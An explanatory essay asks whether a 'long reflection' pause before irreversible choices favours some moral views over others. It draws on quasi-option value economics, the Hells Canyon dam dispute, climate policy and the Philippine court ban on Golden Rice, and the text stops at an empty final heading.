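# Does pausing irreversible choices for reflection favour some moral views over others?

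## The proposal to reflect first, and what it means to favour a moral view

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting from a few centuries to a million years, in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would put off irreversible choices and work out what is valuable. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two philosophers then at Oxford, set out the idea between 2018 and 2022. Both had helped to found effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. The long reflection is the best-known reflection-first plan, meaning one that puts deliberation before irreversible choices.

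Defenders of reflecting first offer it as a goal that people with very different moral convictions could share, because it commits nobody to an answer in advance. But what people lose by waiting depends on what they value. Someone who wants the universe filled with happy lives loses something every year that nobody sets out to settle it, while someone who wants suffering stopped at once may lose something quite different. Deliberation can also change which views prevail, since after a thousand years of debate some will have gained followers and others lost them. So a pause might favour some moral views over others even if nobody meant it to.

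### Safety, then deliberation, then action

MacAskill's case for reflecting first begins with past moral mistakes. In a January 2018 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, he gave the example of Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics but still thought slavery was justified because it let some people have good things in life. People today very probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find as appalling as we find Aristotle's view of slavery, and a civilisation that spread to other stars now would take those beliefs with it.

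He therefore wanted humanity to deal first with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Once that risk was practically zero, and knowledge and technology had advanced far beyond today's, perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. During that time they would not move to the stars or build civilisation in one particular way. MacAskill compared this with the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. Humanity may last for billions of years, he said, so 10,000 years amount to nothing. The proportion is indeed small, since 10,000 years is the same share of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. He did not require the debate to end in agreement, and imagined a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss.

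In another interview in September 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he raised the figure to perhaps a million years. He also thought it reckless to build obedient machines and tell them to find out what is right and then do it. In his view, machines could supply arguments, but people should keep the judgement or hand it over only gradually.

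Ord made reflection the second step of a larger plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach safety, then work out the best use of its potential, then carry that out. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), he compared this order to dealing with a house fire, where one puts out the flames, installs alarms and sprinklers, and only then decides what to do with the building. The reflection phase could be "as long as it needs to be". Ord wanted it to produce conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, unlike the truces of ordinary politics, which reflect who is strong at the moment. If disagreements could not be resolved, he would settle for the best achievable compromise.

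MacAskill's own book, *What We Owe the Future*, followed in 2022. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, quotes it as recommending "many centuries" of reflection before anyone spreads to other stars. The book describes a less academic process, in which different cultures would try out different ways of living, and fairly free migration between them would give some evidence of which societies are better to live in.

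The proposed lengths differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guessed centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote in 2019 of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, of thousands or millions, according to the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*. A recent essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, suggests a shorter period, because it expects that AI could at some point drive more progress in a few years than people would make in a thousand. If that is right, it would change the losses from waiting more than any other amendment to the plan.

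### What waits and what goes on

An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo later, or that would be so hard to undo that nobody would do it. Every version of the proposal gives settling other stars as an example. MacAskill worries that it could lead to lock-in, where one set of values or institutions becomes practically permanent. The first settlers might fix the laws and the distribution of power for everyone who came after, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains in its account of his book, and a world government could have the same effect. Ord also counts deliberate extinction as an irreversible choice. He suggests that a cautious society might require a large supermajority before choosing it, which would guard against accidents but still allow extinction in the unlikely event that people discovered it would be for the best.

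*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from *The Precipice* in which Ord says that life and progress in most areas would continue during the reflection. His model is the Renaissance, which spanned centuries and many fields. Humanity would not need to finish the whole inquiry before acting, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim before each bold step. Ord also allows that some ethical questions may turn out to be more urgent than safety, in which case people should take them up straight away.

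It is less clear whether today's worst suffering would end before the reflection begins. Ord (2020) writes in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the book, that the injustices people inflict on one another and on animals in the meat industry must end, and that humanity can end them if it survives. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that "maybe" humanity would fix poverty and other particularly bad problems on the way to safety. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, he went further and described the reflection as a time of plenty in which today's urgent problems no longer exist. A person who cares most about suffering gives up little by waiting if the worst of it is over before the pause starts. But they may give up a great deal if humanity becomes safe while factory farms are still running, because people who are busy deliberating and wary of large changes could leave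 the farms as they are.

It is doubtful that anyone could sustain such a pause, and MacAskill himself thought it very unlikely to happen in such an orderly way. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, also reports that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt doubts reflection needs to be a distinct phase. But even if the pause would be hard to carry out, it could still be fair.

### Three families of moral view

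The moral views that matter most here disagree about the following choice. Suppose a government can send settlers to an empty planet. Of every hundred people later born there, ninety-nine will have good lives, each worth +10, and one will have a life of agony, worth −100.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, including the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist. Each hundred births add 990 and subtract 100, so the planet gains 890 and the government should send the ships. MacAskill has said he would defend this view in a seminar, though his overall confidence is much more divided. He also argues that it should influence people who find it implausible, because trillions upon trillions of people might live in the future, and even a modest chance that their existence counts as a good gives the distant future great weight.

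A person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here mainly those already alive. If the planet stays empty, nobody is deprived of a happy life. The venture is therefore judged by what it does for the living, such as burdening them with taxes or giving them a refuge. Some versions add that creating a miserable life is wrong although creating a happy one is no benefit, so the one life in a hundred counts against the plan. The view also changes what is bad about extinction. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books recalls that Ord, when younger, sometimes took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, since merely possible people cannot suffer. Someone with a person-affecting view would object that the people who die are not merely possible, but would hold that the loss of all later generations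 adds little or nothing to how bad extinction is.

A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. In its strictest form, the ninety-nine good lives cannot make up for the one in agony, and the ships should stay at home. A milder form multiplies suffering by some weight, and any weight above 9.9 makes the planet's total negative. People who hold such views tend to worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, uses the related term "downside-focused" for value systems that in practice mainly recommend making bad things less likely. Whether a view is downside-focused depends partly on facts, so a person who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could also be downside-focused if the future looked bad enough.

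These families do not cover all of ethics. MacAskill estimated in 2018 that about two thirds of moral philosophers reject consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes determine what is right. But most of those philosophers still need a view on which outcomes are better, and they disagree about that in the same ways.

### Neutral reasons and neutral results

Suppose eight colleagues cannot agree where to have dinner, and one suggests talking it over for an hour because hasty choices are often bad. That reason does not favour the Thai restaurant over the pizzeria, so the suggestion has neutrality of justification, meaning that the reasons for it do not assume that one of the competing views is correct. But the Thai kitchen closes before the hour is up, so the people who wanted Thai food lose their chance, while whoever argues most tirelessly gains. The suggestion therefore lacks neutrality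 of effect, which a policy has when it leaves each view as well placed as before.

MacAskill justifies the long reflection with reasons meant to be impartial between moral views. He told Wiblin and Harris that humanity should commit itself only to things that seem extremely good on "basically whatever moral view" turns out to be correct, such as greater intelligence, more empathy and more time. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that is. He also borrows John Rawls's notion of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. None of this implies that every view will be as strong after the pause as before it. The objections deny that the pause is neutral in its effects, so a defender can't answer them by repeating that the reasons for it are impartial.

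The reasons do rest on assumptions. MacAskill concedes one of them, that people can make at least some progress in moral philosophy. That is a claim about moral knowledge, and someone with any of the three views could accept it. His remark that 10,000 years amount to nothing is harder to call impartial. A holder of the total view will compare the delay with billions of years of future value, and it looks tiny next to them. For a holder of a person-affecting view, 10,000 years are more than a hundred lifetimes, and nobody now alive would see the end of them without radical advances in medicine. The case for thinking before acting is therefore neutral in its reasons, but the argument that the delay matters little depends on which moral view one holds.

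### A test for who gains

A simple inequality makes the comparison explicit. It comes from no published work and serves only as a yardstick for particular cases. Take someone who is confident in one moral view. By that person's standards a pause is worth having when

(p − q) × V > L × T

Here q is the chance that the view guides the irreversible choice if people make it now, and p is the chance that it does so after the pause. V is the value of that guidance. L is the yearly delay loss, meaning what is lost in each year of waiting by the view's standards, and T is the length of the pause in years. The left side is the gain from a better chance of prevailing, and the right side is the total loss from the pause.

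Take two views, each with q = 0.3 and V = 1,000, and a pause of 100 years.

| | p | L | Gain | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| View B | 0.35 | 1 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

Although both views become more influential, B still loses more from the pause than it gains. If p stays the same however long the pause lasts, A breaks even at 1,000 years and B at 50, so both would gain from a forty-year pause. But A's 90 and B's 50 are in different units, so comparing them does not show whether the pause is good on balance. MacAskill considers this kind of comparison between moral theories one of the hard problems in his field.

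The two views' combined chance of guiding the choice rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the extra 0.15 comes from rival moral views, those rivals lose influence and also bear the losses from delay. It might instead come from futures that no considered view would have guided, in which settlers raced one another for resources. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that such a race would destroy most of what anyone could value. This is the best reason to think that a pause could benefit every view at once, though it gives no reason to think that the benefits would be equal.

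Estimating p invites wishful thinking. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Anyone who shares this hope and trusts their own view will set p high, and two opponents can both do so even though at least one of them must be wrong. But p has to be a forecast of what the deliberators would actually conclude. Gloor, in a comment on Larks, gives one reason why p might be low for some views. He says many people build their lives around a cause out of desperation at the state of the world, and fewer would do so during a pause, when the serious problems were solved or on hold. He calls this neither good nor bad in itself. But for a view whose support depends on urgency, p could fall below q, and then a pause of any length would not be worth having.

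A person who is unsure which view is right can also gain by learning. Suppose she gives two views equal odds, and that acting on the right one is worth 1,000 and acting on the wrong one is worth nothing. If she chooses now, she can expect 500. If a pause raises her chance of picking correctly to 0.7, she can expect 700, a gain of 200 before subtracting the loss from delay. The gain doesn't depend on which view turns out to be right. Economists have studied a closely related gain called quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because one expects to learn something before making it. The gain does depend on the quality of the deliberation, and Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, doubts that a shortage of thinking time is the main problem with human judgement. MacAskill, who told Wiblin and Harris that he was about evenly split between consequentialism and its rivals,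 has plenty to learn from a pause. A campaigner who is already certain that suffering comes first expects to learn nothing about that, and can judge the pause only by p, q and the yearly loss.

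## A dam in a canyon and the value of waiting to learn

In the early 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate the value of waiting for information before making an irreversible choice. The person who gained 200 by pausing before choosing between two moral views used a simple version of their reasoning. The economists' work grew out of a dispute about a dam, a concrete choice where people could put prices on much of what was at stake.

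### Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) describes how three parties competed to dam one stretch of it. A consortium of private utilities proposed a dam at a site called High Mountain Sheep in 1957, and a public power supplier proposed another nearby. Then the Department of the Interior wanted to build the High Mountain Sheep dam instead of the consortium. The Federal Power Commission chose the consortium, and the Interior Department sued. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the Commission to consider whether it would be better to delay construction, and whether anyone should build there at all.

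John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, gave expert evidence to the Commission in 1969. He had already studied the Snake River for a 1958 book, which compared dams by their power, flood control and navigation but left out the beauty of wild land. By 1967 he thought this was a mistake. He argued that if people would feel poorer for losing a canyon, the loss is an economic cost of the dam. He also pointed out that a country can still build the dam later if it waits, but can't get the canyon back after building it.

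*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) made a full comparison of the dam and the undammed canyon. It measured the dam's benefit as the money saved over generating the same electricity in the next cheapest way. Fisher and his colleagues expected this saving to shrink as other power stations improved, and a larger, richer population to want more wild places to visit. On their central assumptions, with a discount rate of 9 per cent, the canyon needed to provide only about $80,000 of recreation in its first year to be worth more than the dam over the long run. They estimated that it would provide about $900,000, nearly half of it from 84,000 days of fishing at $5 a day. A conventional comparison would have favoured the dam, because it would have set that $900,000 against a steady $2.9 million a year from the dam. The recreation values were partly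 guesswork, since nobody had systematically surveyed what visitors would pay, but the canyon would still have been worth more than the dam if those values had been ten times too high.

This calculation accounted for irreversibility but not for learning. On the forecasts Fisher and colleagues used, the right policy was to build at once or never, so there was no reason to wait for more information. They acknowledged that an unexpected change, such as a rise in energy costs, could reopen the question.

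Sparing the canyon would also have caused very little hardship. The calculation assumed that other power stations would supply the same electricity if the dam did not, so electricity would cost more but nobody would go without it. Hells Canyon was therefore an unusually easy case for waiting. Nobody built the dam, and Congress protected that part of the canyon in 1975.

### Quasi-option value

Two years later, Arrow and Fisher (1974) added learning to the theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a planner who doesn't know how much a wild area will be worth in future but will find out as time passes, whether or not she develops it. If she ignores the prospect of finding out, she will undervalue waiting, even if she isn't averse to risk. They called the amount by which she undervalues it quasi-option value.

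The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. He showed that someone who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested whether people behave this way, and the subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction.

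A small example shows where the extra value comes from. A planner can dam a canyon now or wait one period to decide. If she builds now, the dam yields 10 in each of the two periods, or 20 in all. If she waits, the canyon yields 2 in the first period from a little fishing and tourism. In the second period she learns whether the canyon is worth 30 or 0, which are equally likely, and can then keep it or build a dam that yields 10.

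Suppose first that she still won't know the canyon's worth when she makes the second choice. Keeping it is worth 15 on average, more than the dam's 10, so she would keep it. Waiting is then worth 2 + 15 = 17, less than the 20 she gets from building now, so she should build now.

But if she will learn the canyon's worth before the second choice, she can keep it if it is worth 30 and build if it is worth 0. Building when the canyon is worth 0 gains her 10, and this happens half the time, so being able to learn adds 5 to the value of waiting. Waiting is now worth 2 + 15 + 5 = 22, and she should wait.

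| Canyon's worth in the second period | Build now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Average | 20 | 17 | 22 |

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, 22 − 17 = 5. It can't be negative here, because the planner can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done otherwise.

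Economists disagreed for some years about what quasi-option value measures. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann replied to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had denied that it is always positive. They said he had confused it with the whole advantage of waiting over building, which in the example is only 22 − 20 = 2. Quasi-option value can even rise while the case for waiting weakens. If the chance that the canyon is worth 30 falls to 0.3, the quasi-option value rises to 6, but waiting with learning is worth only 18 and the planner should build. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and that one should then weigh those benefits against the costs in the usual way. They had never claimed that irreversible choices are always wrong.

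Fisher and Hanemann suggested thinking of quasi-option value as a tax that corrects a planner who forgets about learning. She values waiting at 17 and building at 20, so she wants to build. A tax of 5 on building reduces the 20 to 15, and she correctly waits. But a planner who has already allowed for learning should not apply the tax, because that would count the value of learning twice.

Michael Hanemann's later paper, *Information and the concept of option value*, also separates quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The planner's best option is to build and get 20 if she can't learn anything by waiting, and to wait and get 22 if she can. The information is therefore worth 2, which is the most she should pay for a study of the canyon. The remaining 3 of the 5 in quasi-option value only makes up for waiting being worth less than building when she can't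 learn.

### Adding a delay loss

The 10 that the dam yields in the first period is the value of its electricity at market prices. Suppose that, unlike in Hells Canyon, some people nearby have no other source of power. They can't pay much, so those prices barely reflect their hardship. A planner who cares about them should subtract a further delay loss for that hardship from the value of waiting.

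If that loss is 1, waiting is worth 21 and is still the better choice. If it is 3, waiting is worth 19 and she should build. The two options break even at a loss of 2, well below the quasi-option value of 5, so a delay can be unjustified even when the learning is worth more than the loss it causes.

Two observers could agree about the cost of the dam, the odds on the canyon, the timing of the study and how many evenings people will spend without light, but one could still put the loss from waiting at 1 and the other at 3. The second might hold a suffering-focused view and give hardship three times the weight. The two should then choose differently, even though both understand the case for waiting and accept that learning is worth 5. If the dam would drown a village, the same extra weight on suffering could make the second observer more eager to wait than the first.

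The reason for waiting favours neither power nor wilderness, but waiting keeps the canyon wild and leaves the houses without electricity. A campaigner who is certain that the canyon is worth 30 gets 32 from waiting and 20 from building the dam now, so he gains 12 by waiting. One who is certain that it is worth 0 gets 12 from waiting, so he loses 8. Because both are certain, the quasi-option value is zero for each of them.

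### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Waiting helps only if someone expects to learn something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In the example, if the planner has no study under way and no other way of finding out, the figure is 17 again and the planner should build.

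The study must also be accurate enough to change her choice. Suppose it finds the canyon either valuable or worthless, and is right 60 per cent of the time. If it finds the canyon worthless, there is still a 40 per cent chance that the canyon is worth 30, so keeping it is worth 12 on average, more than the dam. She would keep the canyon whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing. If the study is right 80 per cent of the time, she would act on it, but waiting would still be worth only 19. The study has to be right about 87 per cent of the time before waiting beats building now, so even a fairly informative study may not justify the delay.

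The answer also has to come before the choice, so even a perfect study is no help if it comes out after the second period begins. Likewise, people who propose to reflect for "as long as it takes" have to assume that nothing will force the choice before they finish.

All of this assumes that the planner learns while she waits, but sometimes she can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In such cases the prospect of learning is a reason for at least some development now. They thought this was less common in disputes over wilderness, because biologists can study the medicinal uses of a canyon's plants without flooding it. Moral and political questions could be of either kind. A philosopher can examine an argument about population ethics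 without acting on it, but nobody may know how a new kind of society would work until some people have lived in it for a generation. The version of the long reflection in MacAskill's book, in which different cultures try out different ways of living, depends partly on this second kind of learning and works best if the trials are small enough to stop.

The example allows only a full dam or no dam, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when a planner can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that Henry's effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept a worse present in exchange for a better future. The people without power may well be in that position.

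### When waiting is irreversible too

Krutilla's asymmetry, that one can dam a canyon later but can't undam it, holds only if the dam is still available later. Suppose there is an even chance that the builders will have left for good by the second period. A planner who waits and learns that the canyon is worthless then gets the dam only half the time, so learning is worth 2.5 instead of 5. This brings the value of waiting to 19.5, so she should build now.

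*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the EA Forum, frames this as a practical question about how far we could still get similar benefits, with similarly little harm, from a similar action later if we don't act now. The answer is often "partly". The planner is right to wait only if the probability that the dam will still be an option later is above 60 per cent.

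Climate policy has the same problem on a much larger scale. Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that waits may regret warming it can no longer prevent. But a government that acts makes its power companies buy expensive, long-lasting equipment, and that money can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. The risk of lasting warming is a reason to cut emissions early, while the risk of wasted investment is a reason to wait, so irreversibility alone does not settle which choice is more cautious.

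The economist Charles Kolstad studied this conflict in two papers in 1996. In the first, which Pindyck summarises, a government chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions before and after it learns how damaging warming will be. Which irreversibility matters more depends on how quickly the gases decay compared with how quickly the equipment wears out, and on how much good the cuts are likely to do. In the second, Kolstad used a well-known model of the climate and the economy in which the government gradually learns whether warming is a big or a little problem. Over twenty periods of ten years, only the irreversible spending affected the best policy, so the government should cut less in the near term. The irreversibility of emissions had no effect because temperatures rise slowly enough for the government to correct course later by reducing emissions a little more. Fisher, who had done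 much to make the case for waiting to develop wild land, reached a similar conclusion about the climate with Urvashi Narain in 2003.

These results depend heavily on what the models leave out, and Pindyck notes that they leave out catastrophe. Studies that include it can favour earlier and stricter cuts if the chance of disaster rises strongly with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, but they mostly assume the catastrophes instead of estimating them from evidence. In 2006 Pindyck thought that research had not shown whether governments should act fast or go slowly. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims re-examines the finding that the economic irreversibility is often the larger of the two, for a case with a tipping point that governments can still avoid. He counts political inflexibility as part of the economic irreversibility, since governments find some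 policies hard to reverse. A worldwide pause could also be hard to reverse. If it needs a strong institution to enforce it, that institution may be harder to get rid of than people expected.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports paying to keep options open when a harm might be irreversible, which is one reading of the precautionary principle. He also warns that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm. Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs only one way, but in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* he distinguishes two more substantial meanings. Economists mean that a choice removes options, which he thinks suits climate change. Others mean that it destroys something distinctive that no gain elsewhere can make up for, which he thinks better suits the extinction of a species.

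His distinction matters when someone dies because of a delay. Suppose a patient dies in a clinic that has no power. The planner can still build the dam next year or keep the canyon, so the death has removed none of her options, yet it is irreversible. Anyone who judges a pause only by how many options it keeps open for humanity will miss such losses. One can count the death as a delay loss, as above, but only by giving it a number that the canyon's value could outweigh. People who hold some moral views refuse to do that, so they think comparing 22 with 20 is the wrong way to decide.

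### Learning what is valuable

So far the planner has known what would make the canyon valuable, but not whether the canyon has enough of it. A long reflection is also supposed to answer questions about value itself. Krutilla's field had inherited one such question. Early in the twentieth century Gifford Pinchot, a forester, wanted Americans to use natural resources for the greatest good of the greatest number, while John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, believed that wild nature had value apart from any use. Muir wrote that rattlesnakes are "good for themselves". Krutilla brought wilderness into economics by counting how much people care about it. But Muir thought a canyon would matter even if nobody cared, and a survey of anglers can't show whether he was right.

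The example can represent this disagreement if there is an even chance that Muir is right and the canyon is worth 30 in the second period, and an even chance that it is worth 0. If reflection would reveal the answer, waiting is again worth 22 and building 20. Much of what people would learn in a pause is factual anyway, such as which animals feel pain or how settlers would govern themselves, and the model applies to these questions without change.

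The numbers for the moral part need a common scale. Muir's view implies that the canyon is worth more than the dam, but not how to convert his kind of value into the kind that electricity has, and the planner can't find the right rate by studying the canyon more closely. Suppose one unit of his value should count for only 0.8 of a unit of Pinchot's. The canyon is then worth 24 if Muir is right, the value of waiting falls to 19, and the planner should build.

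A second difficulty is that the people who deliberate also make the later choice. Quasi-option value is never negative because the planner can ignore a study she does not trust. But people who have spent centuries deliberating will believe their own conclusions and act on them. If their conclusions are unrelated to the truth and favour the canyon half the time and the dam half the time, they get 15 on average when they keep the canyon and 10 when they build, so waiting is worth 2 + 12.5 = 14.5. Waiting without deliberating is worth 17, so by today's standards the "learning" has a value of −2.5.

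On these numbers, the deliberators have to be right more than two thirds of the time for deliberation to improve on waiting without it, and about 87 per cent of the time for waiting to beat building now. A geologist's record can be checked against what she finds in the ground, but it is much harder to see how to check a moral philosopher's, and there is dispute over whether moral learning is possible at all. Some philosophers would judge the outcome by idealised values, the values people would hold after reflecting with full information and under good conditions, but an actual period of deliberation might not lead people to those values.

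The delay loss is also a moral quantity, and the planner has to estimate it before she has reflected. Suppose she can't decide between the observer who puts it at 1 and the one who puts it at 3. If she gives them equal odds, the expected loss is 2, and waiting has the same expected value as building. Thinking about how much hardship counts might settle the matter, but she would have to wait to do that. If she waits and concludes that the right figure was 3, the people without electricity will already have borne the loss.

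## Golden Rice as a precautionary delay with a cost in health

The delay of Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, is a harder case than the sparing of Hells Canyon, which left nobody without electricity. The people who might have eaten the rice included children at risk of blindness and death. Both sides feared an irreversible loss. Opponents thought nobody could recall the crop's genes once farmers had planted it, while supporters pointed to children who would never regain their sight.

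### From a prototype to a court ban

The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has extra genes that restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. Biologists made a prototype in 1999, and experienced breeders expected commercial varieties by 2002. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five lacked vitamin A at that time, and that between 250,000 and 500,000 children went blind each year as a result. More than half of the children who went blind died within a year.

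In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow commercial planting of Golden Rice. PhilRice, the government's rice research institute, had applied in February 2017 to run field trials and received a permit in May 2019. Farmers in selected provinces had started planting by late 2022, according to *Philippines Continues Biotech Lead in Southeast Asia* (2022), in which ISAAA, a group that promotes engineered crops, summarises an American government report.

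In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmers' and scientists' network MASIPAG and other petitioners asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The petition also covered Bt eggplant, which is engineered to resist an insect pest. The Supreme Court issued the writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals ruled for the petitioners and revoked the planting permit (Philippine Court of Appeals, 2024).

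The judges had also barred new applications for all other engineered crops, but they withdrew that part in August 2024 because the other applicants had never had a hearing. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling on Golden Rice. The justices were still reviewing the request in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The ban remained in force, and government projects to support the crop had stopped. Even so, Philippine regulators approved another engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial planting in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

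### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with serious harms that may or may not happen. In its weak form, uncertainty does not justify inaction, so a government may take precautions before scientists have proved that a danger is real. Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) quotes a weak version from the 1992 Rio Declaration. That version applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and covers only "cost-effective" measures. The strong form forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until supporters of the activity have shown that it is safe. Only the weak form lets a government consider the sick children when it decides whether a ban is justified.

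The opponents relied on the strong form. In an earlier case about field trials of Bt eggplant, MASIPAG and Greenpeace had argued that the law should presume the crop harmful, especially as nobody had independently studied its safety. The campaign site GMWatch welcomed the 2024 ruling in *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped*, whose full headline adds "until they are proven safe".

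The Court of Appeals' wording was close to the weak form, but its ruling was close to the strong form. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* quotes the judges as saying that the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad, called for action against serious and irreversible damage. Government assessors had already found Golden Rice comparable to ordinary rice. They argued that Golden Rice's genes were unlikely to spread much because rice pollinates itself, and that farmers would grow it in irrigated lowlands, far from the highlands where most heirloom varieties grow.

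However, the judges also had reasons that don't depend on the precautionary principle. They found that the agencies had done none of the independent monitoring the rules required. The committee that endorsed the field trial in one province lacked the local elected official it was supposed to include. Someone who rejects the strong form of the principle could still accept these grounds, and would want the agencies to correct the faults and try again.

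The strong form is also hard to apply consistently. Wesseler and Zilberman cite the philosopher Henk van den Belt, who compares it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to worship God. But there might be a jealous Odin who punishes people for worshipping God, and by the same reasoning they should not worship him. Likewise, if the mere possibility of an ecological disaster is enough to rule out the rice, the possibility that children will die without it is enough to rule out the ban. A defender can reply that there is better evidence for one danger than for the other, but then she is weighing probabilities, which the strong form was supposed to make unnecessary.

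### Inferring the feared cost from the delay

Wesseler and Zilberman asked how much harm a government must have expected from Golden Rice if it was rational to hold the crop back. They studied India, where other researchers had estimated the benefits in detail, and used Arrow and Fisher's approach to the value of waiting.

They first estimated the benefits and ordinary costs, measuring health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. They valued each at $500, a deliberately low figure, and made pessimistic assumptions about how much the rice would help. The health benefits came to $2,784 million in present value. Subtracting about $20 million for publicity and continued breeding left a net benefit, N, of $2,764 million.

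Against this they set the "perceived cost", G, which covers anything else that makes officials hesitate, from ecological risk to the fear of losing an election. Officials don't know at first whether G is real, but they find out at some later date. If they approve the rice now, they get N − G. If they wait, they get N only if the fear proves unfounded, and they get it later. The value of waiting is therefore

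q × h/(μ + h) × N

Here q is the chance that the fear is unfounded, h is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives, and μ is the discount rate. Wesseler and Zilberman set q at 0.5, h at 0.1 (an expected wait of ten years) and μ at about 0.03. Waiting is then worth about $1,067 million. It is better than approval only if G is at least 2,764 − 1,067, or about $1,697 million. Spread over ten years, that is about $199 million a year. The $1,697 million total is 85 times what it would have cost to introduce the rice.

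They estimated the loss in health by comparing the rice's introduction in 2002 with its introduction in 2012. India lost 1,424,680 DALYs to the delay with later years discounted, or about 2.04 million without discounting. The estimate uses a pessimistic scenario, in which the rice removes only about 9 per cent of the roughly 2.3 million DALYs that India lost each year to vitamin A deficiency. About three quarters of the lost benefit was irreversible, because it consisted of deaths, blindness and scarred corneas.

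The threshold for G varies greatly with the assumptions. The first three rows below come from Wesseler and Zilberman, and the last two apply their formula to other inputs.

| Assumptions | Smallest G that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $1.7 billion |
| Delay of exactly ten years, after which the fear is sure to prove unfounded | $0.7 billion |
| Optimistic view of the rice's benefits | $11.6 billion |
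| Each DALY worth $5,000 | $17 billion |
| Answer expected in one year | $1.4 billion |

These figures show how much harm, or political trouble, officials would have to expect for the delay to make sense, not how much harm the rice would do. The main estimate subtracts G in full from the value of approval, although the feared harm has only an even chance of occurring. If G is the size of the harm when it occurs, it has to be twice as large, about $3.4 billion, to justify waiting.

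The monetary value placed on a DALY is a moral choice, so two governments with the same fears about the environment could rightly make different decisions, like the two observers of the dam.

The last row of the table shows why opponents might time their objections. When officials expect an answer soon, they lose less by waiting, so a smaller fear is enough to make them wait. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that the best strategy for opponents is to raise new doubts shortly before a decision, whether or not the doubts are well founded. They suggest that campaigners against engineered crops have done this, though they concede that nobody has studied those campaigners' motives well. If a pause lasts until all doubts are settled, it will favour the side that can more easily raise new ones.

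### Whether there was a crop to approve

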